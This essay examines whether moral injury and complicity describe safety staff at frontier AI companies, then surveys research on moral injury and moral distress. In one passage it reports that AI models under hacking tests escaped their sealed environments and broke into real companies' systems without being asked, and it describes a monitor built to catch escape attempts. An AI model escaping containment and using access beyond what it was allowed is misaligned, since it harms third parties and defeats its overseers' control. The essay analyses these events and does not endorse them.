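# Moral Injury and Complicity among Safety Staff at Frontier AI Companies

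## Safety staff at frontier AI companies and the conflict in their position

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in almost any field and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies employ safety staff, whose main task is to reduce the harm that AI models could do. Some of these staff believe that the models their employer is building could cause a catastrophe, and a few have said so in public. They continue to work there, often because they think their work makes a catastrophe less likely.

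Two older ideas, moral injury and complicity, may help describe the uncomfortable position of safety staff at frontier AI companies. Moral injury, a term from military psychiatry, is the lasting psychological, social or spiritual harm that can follow when a person commits, fails to prevent or witnesses a serious moral wrong, or is betrayed in a serious way. Complicity is a person's responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. It isn't obvious that either idea fits safety staff, and hardly anyone seems to have measured whether it does. The answer depends largely on what these staff do and on why a company would build something it calls dangerous.

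### The work

Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. One branch of the field, interpretability, studies the computations inside a model to find out how they produce its behavior. The field is young. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, as saying that nobody can yet align these systems reliably, but that researchers do have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

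Other safety staff run dangerous-capability tests. They give a model a task, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the steps towards a biological weapon, and see how far it gets in an environment meant to be sealed off. Testers may switch off the model's trained refusals so that these don't hide what it can do. Companies use the results when deciding about release.

Other safety staff work on safeguards to prevent harmful uses of capable models. They train models to refuse requests, build filters that scan requests and answers, and limit who gets access. Policy staff write the company's rules on when it may train or release a model, and deal with governments that might write their own rules.

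Capabilities work, by contrast, aims mainly to make models more powerful, through more computing power, better data or better training methods. The two kinds of work are easier to separate on an organization chart than in their effects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Many researchers count this as an alignment technique, but it also made language models far more useful, which probably sped up the whole field. Other kinds of safety work have similar effects. A reassuring test result clears the way for a release, and a good filter lets a company sell a model that it might otherwise have held back. Much of this work may still reduce risk on balance, though people in the field disagree about which of it does, but safety researchers can't simply say that only their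 colleagues in capabilities are advancing AI development.

### Why a company builds what it calls dangerous

Some employees express this fear themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". These are two people's posts, not a survey of staff. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts poll of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is a minimum and covers only ten years, so he is more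 worried than that typical respondent, though not wildly so.

Why build it, then? The reasoning usually runs something like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, because too many others want it.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are, and those at the front have the most influence over how things go. They see new dangers first, they can study the strongest models, and rivals and governments pay attention to what they do.
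3. To be at the front, a company has to train frontier models itself.
4. That costs enormous sums, so the company needs investors and paying customers, and models good enough to attract both.
5. A careful developer therefore does more good by building than by standing aside.

In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach traces the core of this conflict to the thesis on which Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders also hoped for what they called a "race to the top", in which competition over safety would lead rivals to improve their own practices. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, describes the same thesis without that hope. He says staff there understand the risks well but believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, and so are "locked in a race to get there first".

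Anthropic has argued against stopping alone. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* summarizes the company's case as the claim that a unilateral pause leaves the frontier to the developers with the weakest protections. In February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave much the same reason.

People who reject the argument mostly dispute the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. They say every serious entrant helps make that true. A new competitor gives existing ones a reason to release sooner, trains engineers who later move elsewhere, and, if it succeeds, shows investors they can make money. Anthropic's history is at least consistent with this. Its founders left OpenAI, and five years later the two companies compete for the same business customers. Any entrant can also believe it is more careful than the others, but this cannot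 be true of all of them.

How much this matters depends on how valuable extra time is, and critics can cite Amodei on that point. In an essay of 12 September 2026, quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if it bought "even an extra year or two" for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. If he is right about the benefit of an extra year, losing one would be about as harmful. Nobody can check whether Anthropic's existence has shortened the time available by a year, a month, or not at all, because that depends on what would have happened without the company.

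Defenders of these companies reply that holding back now might let unused computing power accumulate, so that progress later comes suddenly and leaves less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones. The argument is reasonable but speculative, and it would be odd to use it as the main justification for a whole company.

The argument is also used to defend two different decisions, entering the race and staying in it. Someone could think that founding Anthropic made the world more dangerous and that closing it now would add to the danger, because the other developers would continue. The case for staying is often the one that matters to safety staff, since most of them joined an existing company and decide each year whether to remain.

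### The incidents of 2026

This argument had long been about future models, but in 2026 it came to be partly about current ones. During tests of their hacking abilities, models from more than one developer escaped their supposedly secure environments and got into the systems of real companies. As Marks put it, "no one asked them to do this". One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Nolan's 9 September account, some of these actions caused real harm and others could have.

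OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, but the race continued. In the same week as Nolan's report, OpenAI told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public release. By then, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a July letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

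These incidents are strong evidence that safety staff's work is necessary. But they happened during capability tests, which are meant to find dangers before the public is exposed to them. A person who helped design such a test, or the environment around it, could now ask whether her own work had made an incident possible.

The companies have become frank about the risks of AI. In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper calling for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries, and in the same month it filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026) treats the two actions as contradictory. In the public version of the filing, dated 26 October, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages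 of risks* that Anthropic wanted investors' money for a race towards more autonomous AI even as it admitted that "capability could outpace safety".

The posts by Hubinger and Marks are much better evidence of what insiders believe than anything in the risk section of such a filing. Companies that go public routinely list every risk they can think of, partly because an undisclosed risk can lead to a lawsuit. But the warning makes it hard for anyone at the company to claim later that the danger had never come up. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organizations is already suing Anthropic and other developers on roughly that ground, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

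### Equity and the stock market

Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Anthropic's equity had no public market until 19 November 2026, when the company listed on Nasdaq at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion. CBS News, in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), calls this the largest initial public offering in history. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

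*Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026) estimates the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. This average is misleading because more than four in five of those employees joined after the end of 2024, when the company had only about 940 staff, and early hires hold options on far better terms. Options that staff had received by the end of 2023, and had not yet used, let them buy shares for an average of 52 cents each, according to Reuters in *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

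Outside estimates of Anthropic employees' equity vary widely, and Reuters could not verify them. The research firm Sacra thinks about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested (already earned) equity. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees, or 96 percent of the workforce, have more than $1 million. Neither estimate separates safety staff from other employees. The firmest figure is from Anthropic's own filing, which shows that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested.

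Most of this money is not yet cash. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell up to 35 percent more after the company reports its 2026 earnings. After that, most must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 for many of them, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule reduces the risk of insider trading and lets executives speak more openly to staff. But a safety researcher's savings can then depend on the share price for months while she runs tests that might delay the next product.

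Employees who plan to give their money away still have a financial tie to the company. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three shares for each one pledged. A higher share price would give these employees more to spend on causes such as malaria or AI safety, and they may find it easier to wish for with a clear conscience.

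Andrew Benson, the chief executive of Hill, says that Anthropic has had very little attrition and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, IBTimes UK reports in *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Staff may stay for the money or because they like their jobs and believe in them, and low attrition alone doesn't show which.

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. The founders keep 50.1 percent of the ordinary shareholder vote, and staff get a separate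 class of share with votes on a few matters. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. On the day of the listing, Amodei made a promise that sounds stronger. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) quotes him as saying that the company will pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and will not bend to business or political pressure. It is too early to know which position the company will follow when a delay becomes expensive.

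Staff at other companies are in a somewhat different position. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, so its employees are still waiting for a public market in their shares. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), reports that weak investor interest led the company to cut the valuation it is seeking to $1.25 trillion, from at least $1.4 trillion in September. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been publicly traded for two decades, so its researchers are not waiting for a listing in the same way.

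### An invented researcher

Ruth is an invented safety researcher at an invented frontier AI company that plans to go public next year. She tests models for hacking ability, and for eighteen months she has been building a monitor that raises an alarm when a model starts looking for a way to escape its test environment. She believes in the monitor. Over the summer it caught two attempts that the older tools had missed.

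Ruth is less sure about the company. In the spring she warned that one test environment had a gap. Her manager thanked her, agreed that it was a problem, and kept to the date. Nothing went wrong that time. She thinks her employer is probably more careful than at least one rival but is still going too fast. She also has company shares that she cannot sell yet.

If a later model does serious damage, a safety researcher whose monitor helped the model pass its safety checks may be partly responsible. If she sleeps badly, that could be the beginning of a moral injury, the strain of knowing what ought to happen and being unable to bring it about, or the ordinary result of sixty-hour weeks. It might feel different if the company had broken a promise that led her to take the job. She could keep quiet, argue from inside or resign, though her contract limits what she may say after leaving. She may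 be right that someone less careful would replace her, but she also wants to believe it. Some of her colleagues may think she worries too much, while an old friend from graduate school may think she has sold out. If she came to agree with the friend, she would have to work out whether anything she did next could put it right.

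## What moral injury means and how it is measured

Ruth's bad nights alone would not count as moral injury on any of the usual definitions. Researchers mostly agree that the term covers lasting harm that comes from a serious moral wrong. They disagree about who has to have done the wrong, and some now argue that nobody has to have done one.

### Two definitions

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the idea of moral injury in the 1990s after treating American veterans of the Vietnam War whose stories reminded him of Homer's *Iliad*. In the poem, Agamemnon, the Greek commander, seizes the prize of honor that the army had given Achilles, its best fighter, and Achilles refuses to keep fighting for him. *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, a 2026 review, connects Shay's reading to the Greek notion of *themis*, or "what's right", the moral order that a community expects its members to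 respect. Shay thought that commanders broke this order when they made capricious decisions, exposed their men to needless danger or ignored the men's grief.

Shay told St. Louis Public Radio that moral injury requires a "betrayal of what's right by someone who holds legitimate authority", and that the stakes must be high. Under this definition, a soldier robbed by a stranger does not qualify, because the stranger has no authority over him. Nor does a soldier whose sergeant lies about whose turn it is for leave, because the stakes are low.

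The psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues widened the idea in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein et al., 2009). They had in mind the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where soldiers often could not tell fighters from civilians. They cite a 2003 survey in which 20 percent of soldiers and Marines reported responsibility for the death of a non-combatant. They define moral injury as the lasting effects, whether on mind, body, faith, conduct or relationships, of committing, witnessing or not preventing acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". Their separate definition of a potentially morally injurious experience also includes learning about such acts.

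Shay sees the veteran as the victim of somebody else's wrong, whereas Litz also includes wrongs the veteran committed himself, even if no superior was involved. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) accepts both uses and says they differ mainly in the "who" of moral agency. He thinks either kind damages a person's capacity for trust and makes despair, suicide and violence more likely.

*Themis* is a shared standard, whereas Litz's definition also counts violations of a person's own moral code. A soldier can therefore be morally injured by a killing that the rules of war permit, and a soldier with no scruples could commit an atrocity without risking moral injury. Most later researchers combine the two definitions, so their questionnaires tend to cover both betrayal and a person's own acts.

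### How an act becomes an injury

Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint fires on a car that doesn't stop, then finds a family inside. In Litz's model, moral injury begins to develop when he notices a conflict between what he did and what he believes about himself, for instance that he protects civilians. His training and his unit's approval help him accept the shooting, so the conflict often surfaces only after he leaves the military, as *The Psychiatric Ramifications of Moral Injury Among Veterans* also observes.

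Much then depends on how he explains the act to himself. He might blame the bad light that night and the three seconds he had to decide. Or he might conclude that he did it because of the kind of man he is, at home as well as in Iraq, and always will be. Psychologists call this second explanation internal, global and stable. Litz and colleagues expect it to produce lasting shame, and people who feel shame tend to hide. The soldier avoids his friends, his family and the chaplain, who could have shown him that they still accept him or that he can still do good. Without that evidence, he grows surer over time that he is beyond forgiveness.

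Litz and colleagues called this a working model. Nobody had yet studied moral injury systematically, so they borrowed from theories of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and from older research on veterans. One study they cite found that Vietnam veterans who had killed but seen only light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had seen heavy combat without killing. In another, guilt about combat accounted for 30 percent of the unique variance in a combined measure of intrusive memories and avoidance. These findings suggest that what a person did, and how he interprets it, can matter as much as the danger he was in. The studies don't test the model's whole sequence from shame to withdrawal to lasting self-blame, and much of this work relies on veterans' memories of the war.

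In the model, the soldier recovers partly by attributing the shooting to the circumstances. That explanation seems fair for a man who had three seconds to decide, but less fair for one who shot prisoners.

### Guilt, shame and PTSD

Guilt is about a particular act and often leads to amends. A platoon leader who gives a careless order that gets a man wounded, then visits him in the hospital and changes the procedure, is probably acting on guilt. Shame is about the whole self. A medic who froze under fire might skip every reunion because he thinks the others see a coward. Litz and colleagues report that shame generally damages mental health more than guilt does, so they put it near the center of their model. Either feeling can pass in a week, but moral injury lasts longer and may include both. The checkpoint soldier would be a plausible case if, ten years later, he still refused to hold his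 brother's baby.

A person can develop PTSD without having done wrong or been betrayed. A driver who survived a roadside bomb, for example, may still sweat whenever he passes a parked car. The diagnosis requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The person must also keep re-experiencing the event and avoid reminders of it. In *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025) point out that a morally injured person may do neither, and that fear may play little part.

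In On Being's *Beyond PTSD to "Moral Injury"*, Shay instead compares PTSD to a shrapnel wound and moral injury to the infection or bleeding that kills the soldier afterwards. This comparison fits people who have both conditions, but not a drone operator who was never in danger. PTSD also comes first in his comparison, whereas VanderWeele and colleagues allow that either condition can come first or lead to the other.

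They also argue, less convincingly, that the two conditions involve different parts of the brain. Their evidence is that people with certain kinds of frontal brain damage stop behaving morally or lose moral feeling. This may show that a person needs those regions to feel guilty, but it hardly shows that moral injury is a separate condition.

Part of the gap between moral injury and PTSD comes from diagnostic history. When the American Psychiatric Association added PTSD to its diagnostic manual, the DSM, in 1980, the symptoms included guilt about what a person had done to survive. The association dropped that symptom in its next revision. Litz and colleagues suggest that clinicians have since concentrated on fear and may not ask about the events that trouble some veterans most.

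### The Moral Injury Events Scale

The first questionnaire for these experiences was the Moral Injury Events Scale. Nash, Marino Carper and colleagues gave it to Marines who had returned from a war zone (*Psychometric Evaluation of the Moral Injury Events Scale*, 2013). The Marines rated eleven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Two statements about trust fitted badly with the others, so the researchers removed them.

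Six of the remaining nine statements form pairs. In each pair, a Marine rates whether something happened and then whether it distresses him. The pairs cover wrongs he saw other people do, wrongs he committed, and times when he failed to act. The last three are about feeling betrayed by leaders, fellow service members, and people outside the military.

The total therefore mixes what happened with how the person feels about it. A Marine who strongly agrees that he saw wrongdoing and strongly denies any distress gets 7 points for that pair, as does one who mildly doubts that he saw any but is somewhat distressed. The betrayal statements mix the two even more closely, since feeling betrayed is already a reaction. The mixing also makes it harder to learn whether such events harm people. In the Marines' data, the total had a correlation of 0.40 with depression (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect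 one), but a depressed Marine is more likely to say that something troubles him, whatever happened to him in Iraq.

Scores on the scale had a correlation of only 0.08 with the amount of combat a Marine had seen, so the scale was not simply measuring combat exposure.

Researchers also disagree about what the nine statements measure. Nash and colleagues found two groups, transgressions and betrayals. In *Measuring Moral Injury*, Bryan, Bryan and colleagues (2016) found three, with transgressions split into a person's own and other people's. In their two military samples, a person's own transgressions were most strongly linked to hopelessness, pessimism and anger, while other people's were most strongly linked to post-traumatic stress. If they are right, a single total score combines experiences that may do different kinds of harm.

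### The Moral Injury Outcome Scale

In *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* (2022), Litz, Plouffe and colleagues from five countries later built a scale that measures events separately from their effects. They began by interviewing 148 service members, veterans, clinicians and chaplains, then left out anything that merely repeated the standard symptoms of PTSD or depression.

A respondent first reports whether he violated his moral code by acting or failing to act, saw others violate it, or was subjected to such a violation. He then thinks of his worst such experience and rates 14 statements about the past month from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 56. Seven are about shame, such as "I am not the good person I thought I was". The other seven are about broken trust, such as "I have lost faith in humanity". Further questions cover trouble with work, relationships and daily life.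 *Moral injury in animal care workers*, a 2026 study, used this scale partly because it separates events from their effects.

There is still no agreed cutoff for a high score. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a 2025 study of Swedish veterans, reports that people in an Australian sample who scored 37 or more tended to have trouble functioning. It also gives provisional bands, in which 14 to 28 is mild, but warns that scores may not mean the same thing in other populations.

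Litz's data support this warning. In the American part of the study, 70 people who reported no morally injurious event rated the same statements with some other stressful experience in mind. They averaged 20.9, below the 33.6 of those who did report such an event but still within the "mild" band. Israeli veterans who reported a morally injurious event averaged only 14.6. A score of 20 might therefore indicate mild moral injury in one country and stress without moral injury in another.

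### Links to depression and suicidal thoughts

In 2018 Victoria Williamson, Sharon Stevelink and Neil Greenberg of King's College London combined 13 studies with 6,373 participants to test whether people exposed to potentially morally injurious events at work had worse mental health. Exposure accounted for 9.4 percent of the variance in PTSD, 5.2 percent in depression and 2.0 percent in suicidality (correlations of roughly 0.31, 0.23 and 0.14).

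People who have been through such events do somewhat worse on average, but you can infer little about how a particular person is doing from knowing that they have been through one. The three researchers called their conclusions tentative because most of the samples were military and few of the studies were of high quality. In 2022, Litz and colleagues described the findings of earlier research as generally very small and doubted that many would replicate.

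Yet their own scale produced much larger correlations among people who reported a morally injurious event:

| Sample | PTSD symptoms | Depression | Trouble functioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Australia | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Israel | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The two sets of figures are compatible. Williamson's group compared events with symptoms, while the table compares one set of symptoms with another, and people who feel bad in one way usually feel bad in others. The overlap is still strikingly large, because Litz's group had tried to keep PTSD and depression out of the questions. Moral injury may cause both, or the scale may partly measure general misery. Studies that question people only once can't show which.

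One result from the American sample supports the idea that moral wrongs can hurt people even without physical danger. People whose worst event involved no threat of death, serious injury or sexual violence were about as likely to report many PTSD symptoms as people whose worst event involved such a threat. Strictly, the first group could not be diagnosed with PTSD for that event.

Griffin, Maguen and colleagues (2025) found that moral injury was associated with suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among people in high-stress service occupations, even after allowing for other measured factors (*Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*). This doesn't show that the moral injury came first, since a suicidal person may judge their past more harshly.

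Estimates of how many people have had such experiences vary widely. Litz and colleagues estimate that 24 to 40 percent of deployed service members and combat veterans have had one, yet 78 percent of the Americans who tested an early version of their scale reported one. *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, from January 2026, cites a survey of 1,232 veterans, health workers and first responders in which 47.3 percent reported one. Differences in recruitment probably explain some of the variation, and differences in question wording may explain more.

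In 2019, Griffin, Purcell and colleagues wrote in *Moral Injury* that they could not combine the studies into one coherent result because of how researchers had measured events and outcomes. In the 2026 reviews, most of the debate is still about the concept. *Moral orienting systems* describes a long-running tension between precise measurement and a broad idea, and proposes treating moral injury as a kind of disorientation. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* calls for more attention to relationships, which were central to Shay's account. The broad uses of the term have also become broader. Brennan, Roberts and Cole (2024), in *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, include distress caused by injustice at work, which might cover an unfair dismissal.

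### Diagnosis

Moral injury is not a mental disorder in the DSM, but since September 2025 the manual has included moral problems under the entry "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem" (code Z65.8). In December 2024, the American Psychiatric Association's board approved adding the word "moral" to the existing entry. According to the text that VanderWeele and colleagues reproduce, moral problems include experiences that "disrupt one's understanding of right and wrong" or a person's sense that she, other people or institutions are good.

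*DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (2025), the announcement from Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, goes further than the manual, whose entry doesn't use the term "moral injury". The entry also belongs to a group of codes for matters that may need a clinician's attention but that, in the manual's words, "are not mental disorders". Clinicians can now record a patient's moral problem without diagnosing a mental disorder.

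VanderWeele and colleagues, some of whom are from the Harvard program that worked for the change, also propose new definitions. They define moral distress as distress that arises because an experience threatens a person's sense of goodness (in herself, others, institutions or a higher power) or her beliefs about right and wrong. This is much broader than the term's original meaning in nursing. If the distress persists, they call it moral injury. If it also impairs the person's life in ways out of proportion to what her culture or religion would expect, they suggest calling it "moral injury disorder", though they say that nobody has yet shown such a diagnosis to be useful.

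These definitions include victims of strangers, whom Shay's definition excludes. They also include people whom no one has wronged. Someone who loses faith in God's goodness after an earthquake could have a moral injury, and so could someone trapped in a dilemma with no right answer.

The questionnaire that goes with them has a low threshold. A person qualifies if she even "somewhat" agrees that an experience, far enough in the past, has made her question the goodness of institutions, and if it still troubles her. Much of the adult population might qualify. Litz and Kerig (2019), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Moral Injury*, set the threshold at the point where the experience disrupts a person's ability to function. That seems better, since otherwise the term would cover nearly everyone who has ever been disillusioned.

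### Does the term make an illness out of a moral judgment?

A soldier who shot prisoners on orders and condemns himself for it may be judging himself correctly. A clinician who records his self-condemnation as a symptom may be treating a true belief as a malfunction to be removed. Calling it a symptom can also draw attention away from the officers who gave the order. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge related worries, including that medication could replace counseling and that patients could face more stigma.

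Some people in the military dislike the term for nearly the opposite reason, because it sounds to them like an accusation. Nash and colleagues report that the US Navy and Marine Corps trained their personnel to deal with "inner conflict" instead, because some people found "moral injury" pejorative.

Litz and colleagues anticipated the first complaint in 2009, writing that they were not arguing for a new diagnosis and did not want to "medicalize or pathologize" moral distress. In their model, guilt can be useful because it moves a person to put things right, and the lasting damage comes from shame and isolation. Therapists commonly question a patient's beliefs until the patient sees that they are mistaken. "When self-blame is rational and appropriate", a 2017 commentary that Litz co-wrote, argues that this technique has limited use when the beliefs are accurate.

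The outcome scale is less carefully designed. Agreeing with "I blame myself" or "I am disgusted by what happened" raises a person's score, whether or not he was to blame and however disgusting the event was. A torturer who felt no self-blame or disgust would therefore score lower, and appear healthier, than one who felt both.

One way to answer the objection is to separate the pain from what people do about it. Farnsworth and colleagues have argued that moral pain is a normal response to wrongdoing, and that the injury comes from harmful attempts to escape it, such as drinking or cutting off one's family. *Acceptance and commitment therapy for moral injury*, published in September 2026, develops a view of this kind as an alternative to treating moral injury as a syndrome. This answer works fairly well, because the soldier can keep his judgment and still get help with the drinking.

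VanderWeele and colleagues reply that some people's moral struggles seriously disrupt their lives and that treatment for PTSD often doesn't address them. They want chaplains to share the work with doctors and counselors, so that someone deals with the moral question itself. This is a good argument for offering care but a weaker one for recognizing a disorder, because a clinician would first have to decide whether a patient's suffering was out of proportion to what had happened. Her medical training would not equip her to judge how much suffering was proportionate for the man who shot prisoners.

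## Moral distress and its difference from burnout

Ruth's manager agreed with her warning about the test environment but kept to the date. In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton described nurses in a similar position and called their trouble moral distress. He wrote that it arises when someone knows what she ought to do but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" to do it.

Jameton was thinking of constraints such as doctors' authority over nurses, hospital policies that keep treatment going, and short staffing. He contrasted moral distress with moral uncertainty, in which a person doesn't know which values apply, and with moral dilemmas, in which two clear principles require incompatible actions. A nurse in moral distress has already decided what is right, but the hospital keeps her from doing it. According to *The moral significance of moral distress* (2026), Jameton took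 her distress as a sign that the hospital was failing morally, whereas later writers have worried more about its effect on the nurse.

### A patient in intensive care

*Moral distress in health care professionals* (Hamric, Davis and Childress, 2006) describes a patient, Mr. J, who returns to the hospital with fluid on his lungs, heart failure and failing kidneys. The staff put him on a breathing tube and sedate him. When he wakes agitated, they restrain his hands, so he no longer has any say in his care. Then he bleeds from the gut and has a stroke. He may need bowel surgery if he ever becomes stable enough.

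Suppose a nurse caring for a patient like Mr. J concludes that the treatment is only prolonging his death. She still has to turn him, draw his blood and clear his airway, and he flinches each time. The physician disagrees, and she has no authority to stop the treatment. She could go over the physician's head, ask for an ethics consultation, carry on, or refuse the assignment, in which case a colleague would do the same things to him. In 1993 Jameton called this choice a "second-order" dilemma, because it concerns what to do about the obstacle to acting on her judgment.

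He also distinguished initial distress from reactive distress. Initial distress is the frustration, anger and anxiety a nurse feels when she meets the obstacle, and reactive distress is what she feels if she doesn't act on it. A nurse who objects loudly and loses may feel a lot of initial distress but very little reactive distress.

Jameton's word "knows" implies that the nurse is correct about the treatment, but she would feel much the same if she were mistaken and the physician were right. In *Moral distress*, Brown and Solbakk (2026) therefore require only that she believe she is right.

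### The dispute over the definition

Wilkinson, who studied moral distress soon after Jameton named it, added internal constraints, such as self-doubt, a need for approval and years of training in following orders. With these included, moral distress covers a nurse who could have called the ethics committee but was afraid of looking foolish. But her distress is weaker evidence about the hospital than the kind Jameton described, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary guilt about lacking the courage to act.

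Fourie (2017), in *Who Is Experiencing What Kind of Moral Distress*, distinguishes extending the term "moral distress" to new situations from extending it to people other than nurses. In earlier work she had dropped the requirement of constraint, pointing out that a nurse's colleagues often sincerely disagree with the nurse about what is right rather than arbitrarily blocking her. Fourie's definition covers psychological responses to morally challenging situations in general, including conflicts of values. A doctor torn between saving a child with a blood transfusion and respecting parents who refuse it on religious grounds would therefore qualify. But under this broader definition, the diagnosis no longer suggests a remedy. A hospital that finds moral distress in Jameton's sense can look for the rule or hierarchy that causes it, but it may be able to do little about some decisions being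 agonizing.

*A Broader Understanding of Moral Distress*, by Campbell, Ulrich and Grady, presents six kinds of distress that the traditional definition excludes. In one case, a psychiatrist persuades a reluctant patient to take a medication for depression, and two weeks later she kills herself with an overdose of it. He reviews the case and still thinks he made the right decision, but he feels terrible. Nobody stopped him from doing what he thought was right. Campbell and colleagues still count his reaction as moral distress, which they define as negative feelings or attitudes towards oneself in response to involvement in a situation one sees as morally undesirable.

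Their definition covers cases of bad luck, but it seems to exclude one of Jameton's central cases. It requires negative feelings towards oneself, so a nurse who is furious only with the physician would not qualify.

In *Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress*, Morley, Bradbury‐Jones and Ives (2020) require neither certainty nor constraint for moral distress. They interviewed 21 critical care nurses in the United Kingdom, most of whom described their moral judgments as feelings or intuitions rather than knowledge. One nurse, Elizabeth, said that decisions about dying patients felt like a "gamble on someone else's existence". Morley and colleagues define moral distress as psychological distress directly caused by a "moral event", which may be a constraint, a conflict, a dilemma, a tension or uncertainty.

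This change may help people work together. A nurse who thinks only she sees the truth has little reason to listen to the physician, but if she admits to doubt, she might find that he shares it. The interviews are reasonable evidence that uncertainty distresses nurses, though 21 people are too few to show how common this is.

Critics of the broad definition say it makes the term "moral distress" nearly useless for diagnosis or analysis. Wocial, for example, thinks that many supposed cases of uncertainty are really cases of internal constraint. A new surgeon with too many difficult patients may say he doesn't know what to do when he is really afraid to tell his seniors. Morley and colleagues reply that what he should do may be obvious to an observer but not to him. They also argue that it would be an injustice to deny people like Elizabeth the term. This seems too strong, since a hospital can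 take Elizabeth seriously and still call her trouble moral uncertainty.

Their better suggestion, which builds on Fourie's, is to name each type by its cause, such as "moral-constraint distress" and "moral-uncertainty distress". Much of the dispute is then only about wording. Researchers still have to decide which types a survey should count, because a hospital that counts every type will report far more moral distress than one that counts only moral-constraint distress.

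Brown and Solbakk propose that all the cases share a collision between a moral "I must" and an "I can't". In their view, the "I can't" can come from the limits of human life as well as from hospitals or personal failings. The psychiatrist, for example, may feel that he must prevent an overdose that has already happened. They admit they cannot rigorously establish this account, and it will mainly persuade readers who recognize the feeling.

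Research still usually starts from Jameton's version. All but two of the studies reviewed in *Moral distress among healthcare professionals in long-term care settings* (2025) did so.

### Moral residue and the crescendo model

The nurse may still be upset long after her patient has died or gone home. Webster and Baylis called this lasting distress "moral residue". *Adverse Moral Selection* (2026) describes it as what people carry from times when they compromised themselves or others compromised them.

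In *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* (2009), Epstein and Hamric modeled how this residue accumulates. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a nurse's distress is normally 1 on a ten-point scale. It climbs to 6 while she treats a patient like Mr. J, then falls only to 2. With the next such patient, it climbs to 7 and settles at 3. Epstein and Hamric expect that a nurse whose distress keeps rising this way will go numb, object on grounds of conscience more and more often, or burn out and leave.

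The model came from interviews with nurses and physicians, and it fits what many of them say. But testing it properly would require following the same people through several episodes to see whether their distress between episodes rises. *Triggers and factors associated with moral distress and moral injury in health and social care workers* (2024) reports a lack of such long-term data.

Studies that follow people over time help only partly. During the pandemic, two found that moral distress predicted later burnout, but *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* (2023) points out that neither tested whether burnout also predicted later moral distress. The reverse is quite possible, since an exhausted nurse may find her fifth dying patient harder than her first because she is exhausted, even if she carries no moral residue.

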